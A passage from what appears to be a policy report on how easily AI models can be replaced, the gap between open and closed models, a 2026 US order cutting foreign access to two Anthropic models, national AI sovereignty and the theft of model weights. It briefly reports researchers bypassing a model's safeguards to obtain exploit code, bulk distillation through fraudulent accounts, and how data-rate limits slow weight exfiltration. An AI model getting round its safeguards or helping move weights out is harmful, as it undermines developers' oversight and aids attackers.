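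No market has yet provided a fair test of the claim that selling chips keeps buyers dependent. The American and Chinese governments decide which chips Chinese firms may buy, and Huawei cannot fill its orders even in China. A fair test would need a country where companies could buy American chips or Huawei's without a long wait or political pressure, and where Huawei charged less for the same amount of computing.

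One test is how big a discount companies with years of CUDA code would want before giving up Nvidia, compared with newcomers of similar size that have none. If the established users held out for 40 percent and the newcomers for 10, past sales would be forcing rivals to offer an extra 30 percentage points off to win Nvidia's existing customers, and Huang and Sacks would be largely right that selling chips keeps buyers dependent. If both groups switched at the same discount, customers would be staying because Nvidia's chips are better and alternatives are scarce, and selling more chips today would do little to keep them once a rival caught up.

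## How easily can one model replace another?

The Kenyan company that makes the Nairobi clinic's assistant can connect it to a different model in an afternoon, but making sure the new model writes patient notes as well as the old one can take much longer.

### What a replacement involves

Connecting to a different model is simple because many providers accept API requests in the same format. On a routing service such as OpenRouter, a developer can switch models by changing a name in the settings, and can list a second model to take over if the first fails. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argue that routing tools have removed most of the work of moving between APIs.

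The company then has to revise its prompts, the standing instructions it sends with each request, because models respond differently to the same wording. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous and advises developers to set explicit limits (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). If the old model left a field blank whenever a nurse's dictation was unclear, the company may have to tell K3 to do the same.

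Testing takes longer. The company might run 500 past consultations through the new model and ask clinicians to compare the notes. It has to repeat this for each provider it considers, because the same model can perform differently from one provider to another. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) shows that companies running the same open-weight models differ in speed, reliability and answer quality as well as price. The more expensive providers were consistently faster, but their prices didn't indicate whether the answers would be good enough for a particular task. Quality also changed over time, so the company would need to keep testing after the switch.

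If the company fine-tuned the old model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own notes, it cannot transfer that work to the new one. Fine-tuning produces changed weights that fit only the old model, and the supplier of a closed model usually keeps them. The company can reuse its training examples, but it has to pay to train the new model on them.

An assistant that only drafts text needs little besides the model. An agent that also books appointments and orders tests needs a harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and handles failures. It also needs accounts and permissions in each of the clinic's systems. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, counts such arrangements among the costs of leaving a supplier. Shared standards for connecting models to tools let a developer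 reuse some of this work with a new model, but the harness may still need changes if its developers built it around how one model behaves.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in quality. If a model has a chance ε of making an error at each step, and nothing corrects its errors, the chance that it gets through T steps without one is

(1 − ε)^T

A model that errs once in 1,000 steps succeeds at a 100-step task 90 percent of the time, while one that errs once in 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps would be almost the same.

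Finally, the customer's lawyers and security staff have to approve the change. Taboga points out that hospitals, banks and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model file provides neither. An inference provider that runs the file can sign a contract, but the customer has to review that provider too. A customer that has committed to a year's spending with its old supplier may end up paying both.

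How much of this work applies depends on the user:

| | Chat user | Firm that calls a model through an API | Firm whose agents run its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Opens another website | Changes a setting | Changes a setting and renews permissions in many systems |
| Prompts | Few or none | Revises a handful | Revises the instructions for every agent and tool |
| Testing | Asks a few questions | Reruns saved cases | Runs whole jobs on both models and compares them |
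| What stays behind | Chat history and saved preferences | Fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuned versions, agents' memories and staff routines |
| Contract | Free account or monthly subscription | Often pay as you go | Security review, liability terms, perhaps a spending commitment |

### When a switch pays for itself

A firm can work out how long it would take to recover the cost of a switch:

payback time = one-off cost of switching ÷ monthly saving

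Suppose a firm pays $1.2 million a year for a model and could pay $0.3 million for another that does the job equally well. Switching would save it $75,000 a month. If the switch costs $300,000, the firm recovers its money in four months. If AI agents run the firm's work and the switch costs $3 million, it takes 40 months.

No model stays competitive for 40 months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading models at the end of the study had only a fifth of the market four months before the study ended, and that none of them existed ten months before it ended. A firm that made the $3 million switch would therefore have reason to switch again long before the first move had paid off. The second move should be cheaper, though, because the firm can reuse its tests and much of its harness. If that cut the cost to $1 million, the move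 would pay off in about 13 months.

The same arithmetic limits how much extra a supplier can charge because leaving is expensive. A firm that plans a year ahead won't spend $300,000 on a switch that saves less than that within the year. Its current supplier can therefore charge up to about $600,000 a year when an equally good rival charges $300,000. If the switch cost $3 million instead, the supplier could keep charging $1.2 million.

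Token prices can exaggerate the saving from switching to a cheaper model. Moonshot listed Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on a standard set of tests. Taboga reports that running the tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5. A firm that spent $1.2 million a year on Fable 5 might expect to pay $360,000 for K3 based on list prices, but about $520,000 based on the test costs. K3 also produced text at less than half Fable 5's speed.

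Even so, some firms switch when the savings are large. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### What customers have done

Taboga infers from prices that switching costs are substantial. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they cost about six times as much as open models, which reached about 90 percent of their performance. (The average prices he quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight.) The figures come from a study by the economists Nagle and Yue, who estimated that moving suitable work to open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide, as MIT Sloan reports.

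This inference is doubtful because switching models is easiest on OpenRouter. A customer who can change models by editing a setting doesn't need to pay six times as much to avoid switching. Testing a replacement may account for some of the premium, but a better product could account for the rest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the previous ones. A model with 90 percent of the leader's score may be worth far less than 90 percent as much to a firm that needs it to complete 100 steps in a row.

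Taboga's more recent figures show that the weekly volume of the closed American models on OpenRouter, those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Their share of the platform's tokens still fell from 62 percent to 23 percent, because everything else grew almost sixteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. The fall in share therefore doesn't rule out lock-in, since most existing customers may have stayed while new work went to cheaper models. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model that predicts a similar split, in which customers with low-value uses take the cheap open model, those with high-value uses keep the premium one, and those in between may use both.

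*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter before and after three model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers quickly moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not visibly fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gained users quickly without obvious loss to its rivals. Customers seem to upgrade readily within a model family, where their prompts are more likely to keep working, and to move less between families.

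Fradkin found this loyalty puzzling, because customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more than twice as much per token and scored lower on a coding test, 60 percent to Gemini's 73. He suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Google was also limiting access to the free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time, which held back its use.

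Fradkin's first study found that popular coding applications such as Cline drew on a mix of models. His later study with Demirer and colleagues, which also had data on firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90 percent of their use on one. The two results are compatible because each user of an application like Cline picks a model, so the application can show a mix even if every user sticks to one. The data on firms are the better guide to how easily a business switches, and they suggest that most firms try alternatives without relying on them.

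Customers are slow to switch providers even when the model stays the same. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts its price for a model by 10 percent, its customers' use of that model rises by only slightly more than 10 percent. If customers saw the providers of a model as interchangeable, a small price cut would attract most of the traffic. However, the estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, and customers may respond more to lasting ones.

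Users also stay with old versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models from May, found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still received more requests than any other model family in the sample, including the newer V3.2. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes a related "Glass Slipper" effect, in which users who find early on that a model suits their task tend to keep using it. This satisfaction looks like lock-in in the data, but it would not stop customers from leaving if the model disappeared or became much more expensive.

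Taboga's main evidence comes from stock markets, which show what investors expect customers to do. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6 percent, while those of two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, fell 35 and 17 percent. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell 5.0 percent, and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8 percent.

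Taboga concludes that K3 threatened companies that sell little besides a model, and that products, contracts and customer relationships protected the American developers. He acknowledges that company earnings and news of the war with Iran also moved prices during the same days. The pattern fits his explanation, but we can't tell from it how much of the protection comes from switching costs.

### Switching costs by design

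Narayanan and Kapur expect model developers to create such protection deliberately. Like Evans, they think the leading models differ little and expect prices to fall towards the cost of running them. To avoid this, developers are selling products that are harder to switch away from.

A supplier can make its model harder to replace by storing what a customer builds up over time, such as an assistant's memory, uploaded documents, custom skills and fine-tuned versions. It can also offer prepaid credits and multi-year agreements, or bundle AI with software that the customer already pays for, as Microsoft does with Copilot. Narayanan and Kapur worry most about agents sold as "digital workers", which work with every team and learn things about the firm that nobody has written down. Without a way to transfer that knowledge, they write, such an agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot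 be fired". Anthropic took a step towards selling such agents with Claude Tag in June 2026.

They also see obstacles to tying customers in. Much of a company's data already sits in systems run by firms like Salesforce and SAP, where AI developers can't easily reach it. Experienced buyers will demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and open standards may keep agents easy to replace. OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace for customised chatbots has so far failed to tie customers in.

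Taboga calls switching costs substantial and Narayanan and Kapur call them minimal, but they are mostly describing different purchases. The costs Taboga lists come from features of products, such as chat histories and configured coding agents. Narayanan and Kapur call switching easy only for customers who buy plain access to a model. They disagree directly about the price gap on OpenRouter, where customers do buy plain access. Taboga takes the gap as evidence of switching costs, while Narayanan and Kapur expect today's high prices to fall as the shortage of computing capacity eases and progress slows. Fradkin finds loyalty even where switching is technically easy, which counts against Taboga's explanation. The same results also count against Narayanan and Kapur, because customers evidently don't regard the leading models as the same.

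In the competition between countries, it matters who controls the part that is hard to replace. Programmers who have organised their work around Cursor, an American product, may find it hard to give up. Its developer built Composer 2.5 on a Chinese model, but can replace that model with another.

### How a capability spreads

A customer can replace a model only if someone else has a comparable one. Apart from theft of the weights, capabilities spread to other developers in three main ways.

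Publishing a model's weights is the quickest way to let other companies run it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own service. Within days it had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. Other companies could then run the model on their own chips.

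Distillation copies part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

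Taboga gives two reasons why distillation may fall short. First, a copy may be worse at recovering from errors. Developers now train leading models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, so it gets practice recovering from its own mistakes. A copy learns from examples of the original's work, which may not cover the situations that the copy's own mistakes create. One error then leads to more, which hurts performance most on long tasks. Second, developers can hide a model's intermediate reasoning and show only a summary, which removes the most useful material for training a copy. They can also block accounts that appear to be collecting answers in bulk.

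Developers also find the same methods independently. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the main advances, from larger models to reinforcement learning, have reached the leading developers at nearly the same time. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Rediscovering a method takes skilled researchers and a lot of compute, so it mainly helps developers that are already close behind.

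### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the combined effect of these routes. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

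Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. That gives a gap of

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

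The British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, before it had tested Kimi K3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate, from Epoch AI in October.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
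| Raschka | General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, models released by June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
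| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new work. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the answers may end up in its training data by accident. A firm that chooses a replacement from published scores may therefore find that it performs worse than expected, which is another reason to run its own tests. All of these figures start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out any time its developer had the model before then.

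The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models varies widely by task. Axios reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week after K3's release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 well below the leading American models in cybersecurity, though better than the previous open leader, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions sold to customers would have helped less with such an attack.

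The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may explain K3's uneven results. That would fit Taboga's point about long tasks, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on security work. Either way, in July 2026 K3 could replace Fable 5 for a web designer but not for a company testing its own defences.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

As with chips, prices and market shares can't show whether customers stay with a model because switching is costly or because they prefer a better product, but a case where they are forced to switch can. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses lost access without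 warning.

The records of firms whose agents ran on those models could settle how replaceable models are for the most dependent customers. Records from firms that waited for access to return, or fell back on an older Claude model, would help little. If a firm moved to another developer, the time and money it spent before its agents worked reliably again would show how hard it was to switch. Any lasting drop in the quality of the work would measure the difference between the models. If most of these firms recovered within a few weeks, supplying models gives a country little hold over foreign businesses. If recovery took most of a year, agents would be worth competing for even though plain access to a model is easy to replace.

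## Can a supplier state use AI access as leverage?

Firms that lost access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 could look for another supplier. Foreign governments had a larger worry, which was that the United States might one day use the threat of such a cut-off as leverage. A state has leverage when it can change another state's behaviour by threatening to withhold something that state depends on.

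### How dependence becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known theory of such leverage in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

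Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the same pattern, with a few products and the clouds that serve them as the hub. Anthropic has already shown how much a supplier can see of its users' activity. In September 2025 it detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude against about thirty organisations, and estimated that Claude was doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own chips, its developer would not have been able to see any of this activity.

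A state can conduct surveillance in secret, but it has to make threats openly, so the target can weigh them against its alternatives. A threat is strong if the target has few other suppliers, would need a long time to replace the product, and would suffer more from a cut-off than the supplier would.

A government can give the same order to every company under its jurisdiction, so suppliers should be counted by government. By that count, frontier models have only two suppliers of any size, the United States and China. A Danish firm that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI still depends on a company under US jurisdiction.

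The time needed for replacement affects both sides of the calculation. Suppose a country's firms pay $20 million a month for foreign models that are worth $60 million a month to them. Ignoring the cost of the switch itself,

target's loss = (value − price) × months to replace

A cut-off costs the firms $40 million if they can find an equally good model in one month, and $960 million if it takes two years. The supplier loses $20 million a month in sales, and keeps losing them after its customers have switched. But during a shortage, a supplier that can't meet demand can sell the same chips or computing time to somebody else, so carrying out a threat costs it almost nothing.

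### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

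The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never before applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

The letter's legal basis was contested. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never applied that regulation to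 every foreigner in the world. The letter also contradicted the department's earlier advice that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws for them and, in one case, written code to exploit one. David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the software flaws minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but if its tests are right, the ban denied foreign hackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere,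 at least for this task.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government computing power for testing future models and expanded early access to them.

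The order therefore did change Anthropic's behaviour, but Washington asked nothing of foreign governments, so they could not have regained access by making concessions. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the Pax Silica partnership on technology supply chains, says the curbs were designed to keep infrastructure safe. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, likewise argues that nobody should read them as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

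Rozenshtein mentions a less flattering possibility, that the order was part of a campaign against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. But it did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On any of these accounts, the order was not aimed at America's allies.

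They still learned how exposed they were. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic however its customers connected. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for AI can be "unplugged overnight" (Euronews, 2026). The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the European Union to team up with countries such as Canada and Singapore (Fortune, 2026).

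President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter with other G7 leaders and the heads of the American AI companies on 17 June. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), they explored how "trusted partners" could deploy the most advanced models. Although France has its own model developer, Mistral, Macron first sought to regain access to the American models.

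### How many customers switched

There seems to be no public data on how many customers left Anthropic or where they went. The closest evidence comes from Kilo, which makes a coding tool that works with many companies' models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, had been the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since the news broke. This is weak evidence, because a ranking after the event can't show how many users came from Fable 5, and Kilo was promoting the alternatives.

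Use of closed American models on OpenRouter grew strongly between January and July, so its broader figures don't suggest that customers were leaving them in large numbers. But figures like these could easily fail to show a temporary dip in June, or some new customers choosing non-American models from the start.

The episode was also a mild test. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms can have built much around it, and they could fall back on an older Claude model without changing supplier. However, Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already put the withdrawn models into production and stopped in the middle of their work. A year-long cut-off from every American model would be a more severe test.

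### What a government can withhold

A government's power to cut off supply depends on whether the user has a service, a file or a machine.

| | What the supplier's government can stop | When users feel it | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | All use | Within hours | Requests and answers |
| Published weights | Later versions, and hosting by its own companies | When their copy becomes outdated | Nothing, if users run their own copy |
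| Installed chips | Support and spare parts | When something fails or needs updating | Usually little of the work they do |
| New chips | Future deliveries | When they need to expand | The size and destination of the order |

Closed models are the easiest to withdraw, but a user who can find a comparable one may recover quickly. Published weights cannot be recalled. The United States had a similar problem with strong encryption. It restricted exports in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the methods had spread through academic papers and free software.

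A country that can't buy more chips feels the loss more slowly than one that loses access to closed models, but it may take longer, possibly years, to find another source. Chips already installed keep running, although the November 2026 US rule on remote access can limit whom their owners may serve.

The clearest concession so far came in exchange for chips. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its technology cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus with American hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as an example of using access as a diplomatic tool. The deal doesn't show that threatening to withdraw existing supplies would work as well, because it offered something new and the Emirates may have wanted closer ties with Washington for other reasons. But unlike the June order, it involved a real demand on a foreign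 government.

China could use the same methods, since it has its own export controls and could stop its developers from publishing future models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing will do when a Chinese developer builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted such a model for the end of 2026. Beijing might require licences, keep the model private or let the developer release it. If Beijing kept it private, countries that rely on Chinese weights in case Washington cuts off their access would keep their old copies but get no new ones.

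### What dependent countries can do

Governments that want protection usually speak of "sovereign AI", a term with several meanings. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring it as the share of a country's compute and available frontier models that comes from domestic sources. The paper compares a country without its own models to an air force that flies foreign-built aircraft and always needs the foreign partner. A country with one small data centre could score 100 percent on this measure by using nothing foreign, so the paper measures national power separately. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, quoted by The Decoder, defines sovereignty as being able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. This definition suits the question of leverage better, because a threat to cut off access fails if the target can carry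 on without the supplier.

Woodward and Rogoyski think training frontier models is out of reach for almost every country. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper protections.

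A government can negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation in advance and exceptions for allies. Some governments have something to offer in return. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips. But a supplier state can break its promise in the kind of crisis the promise was meant for.

Control of inference is more dependable. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can run models for its ministries, hospitals and power grid in data centres under its own law. But this requires chips, and many countries have few. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors used for AI.

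Those data centres need a model that nobody can withdraw, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of open weights at home and regularly practising a switch to them. A copy hosted by someone else would not be enough, because a government could close the service. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, which would cost $1.3 million to $1.9 million at an assumed $20,000 to $30,000 each, before servers, networking and power. A country with $50 million to spend on chips could equip 26 to 39 installations of this size. That would cover its most important public services but far from all the AI use in its economy.

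American pressure could also weaken this hedge. Just Security reports that after Kimi K3's release in July 2026, American officials floated ways to restrict access to Chinese models. If Washington pressed its allies to adopt similar limits, both their main supply and their reserve could depend on American decisions. Weights already stored at home would still work, but a government might be unwilling to defy Washington by using them.

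Small countries can also pool their money. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, and the Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Pooling makes larger machines affordable, but it doesn't change where the chips come from. The Sovereign AI Index, published by CNAS in April 2026, found that about 70 percent of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that countries which build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly end up depending on another layer of the American stack.

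Even so, stored weights and installed chips together give a country a system that no foreign government can turn off remotely, which it lacked in June 2026. The system will wear out if new chips stop arriving. It will also fall behind as newer models appear, but much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need the newest model.

### Whether leverage survives its use

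Critics of the June order argue that the United States loses its leverage by using it. CEPA has published the view that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Washington has made open models more attractive. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may avoid the American stack and would probably turn to Chinese AI instead. If they do, each cut-off will leave the United States with fewer customers to threaten.

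Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system even though the United States was an ally and had not cut it off.

Europeans kept using GPS, but most new phones receive several systems at once, so the United States lost most of its power to leave them without navigation. The same could happen with AI. A hospital that uses Claude every day and has a tested copy of an open model ready still counts towards America's market share but gives Washington little leverage. Counts of lost customers may therefore understate how much the June order weakened American leverage.

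The counterargument is that no model outside the United States equals the best closed models. Macron's search for a way to regain access to them supports this, as do some test results. A British and American test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most severe result was the ability to run any code the model chose, which the best closed models achieved for about twenty of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none. A government defending its networks against attackers who have one of the best closed models would be reluctant to rely on K3. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even a restriction that eventually fails can do harm for months or years first.

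But this reply depends on a lead in capability and gives little reason to value market share. If open models catch up with a closed model within months, the threat to withhold that model loses force just as quickly, however many customers the model has. The United States can renew the threat only by producing a better model. A country with a small market share and the only model able to do some vital task would have more leverage than one with most of the market and several close competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading at all. If they are right, even a leader's leverage would always be brief.

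Nobody has yet openly threatened to withdraw AI models unless another government gives way on something unrelated, such as a tax on American technology companies or a contract with Huawei. If several countries faced such a threat at once, and those with a tested reserve refused while otherwise similar countries without one gave in, that would show that the second group gave in because they feared losing access to models. Fear of tariffs or of losing chips would not explain the difference, because a stored model protects against neither.

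## Model security: stolen weights and hidden flaws

People use "model security" for two worries. An American developer wants to stop anyone from stealing the weights of its closed models. The Nairobi clinic wants to know whether the Chinese model it relies on could harm it.

### What stolen weights are worth

Whoever steals a closed model's weights can run the model without paying, without its safeguards and without the owner seeing how they use it. The owner keeps its own copy, so it loses only exclusive control, and it would lose much of that anyway once somebody published an equally good open model. The thief therefore mainly gains time:

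time gained = time until a comparable open model appears − time needed to get the stolen one running

Recent open models suggest that the wait is about four to six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported a more worrying case in November. An American developer had found in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits (programs that break in through a software flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

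A thief who stole a model on its release day would therefore have gained four to six months, minus setup time. Stealing it three months before release would have added three more months.

Those months matter most in hacking. Attackers with a copy of Mythos in April could have searched for the flaws that Anthropic's partners were still fixing. The months would also matter a lot if AI came to do most AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to build the next one and erase the lead that Amodei wants democracies to keep. If developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models, a comparable open model might not appear for years.

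For ordinary business, a stolen model is worth little. A company that drafts patient notes can already use a cheap open model, and it could not openly sell a service based on a stolen one. Stealing weights saves a country the compute needed to train the model, but it still needs chips to run it, and Chinese developers are already short of those. Distillation offers part of the same gain without a break-in. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI concluded that the technique significantly shortens development.

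### How well developers guard their weights

There is little public evidence on how well developers protect their model weights, and most of it is old, because developers rarely describe their defences in detail. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of protection. It concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

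Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls around its most capable models. It did not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted the company. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps because the weights are large files. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about 5.6 terabytes. An intruder could copy them in about 12 hours at a gigabit per second, but would need 52 days if they had to stay below 10 megabits per second to avoid notice.

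Weights have leaked before. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers put a version of an unreleased Mistral model online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China, but he took documents about chips and data centres, not weights. There seems to be no public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few signs and a victim might keep quiet. China also has a motive to steal. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that shortages of capital, talent and chips push China towards illegitimate methods.

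### Three ways a foreign model can do harm

The clinic has nothing to steal, but it could suffer in three ways from relying on a model made abroad.

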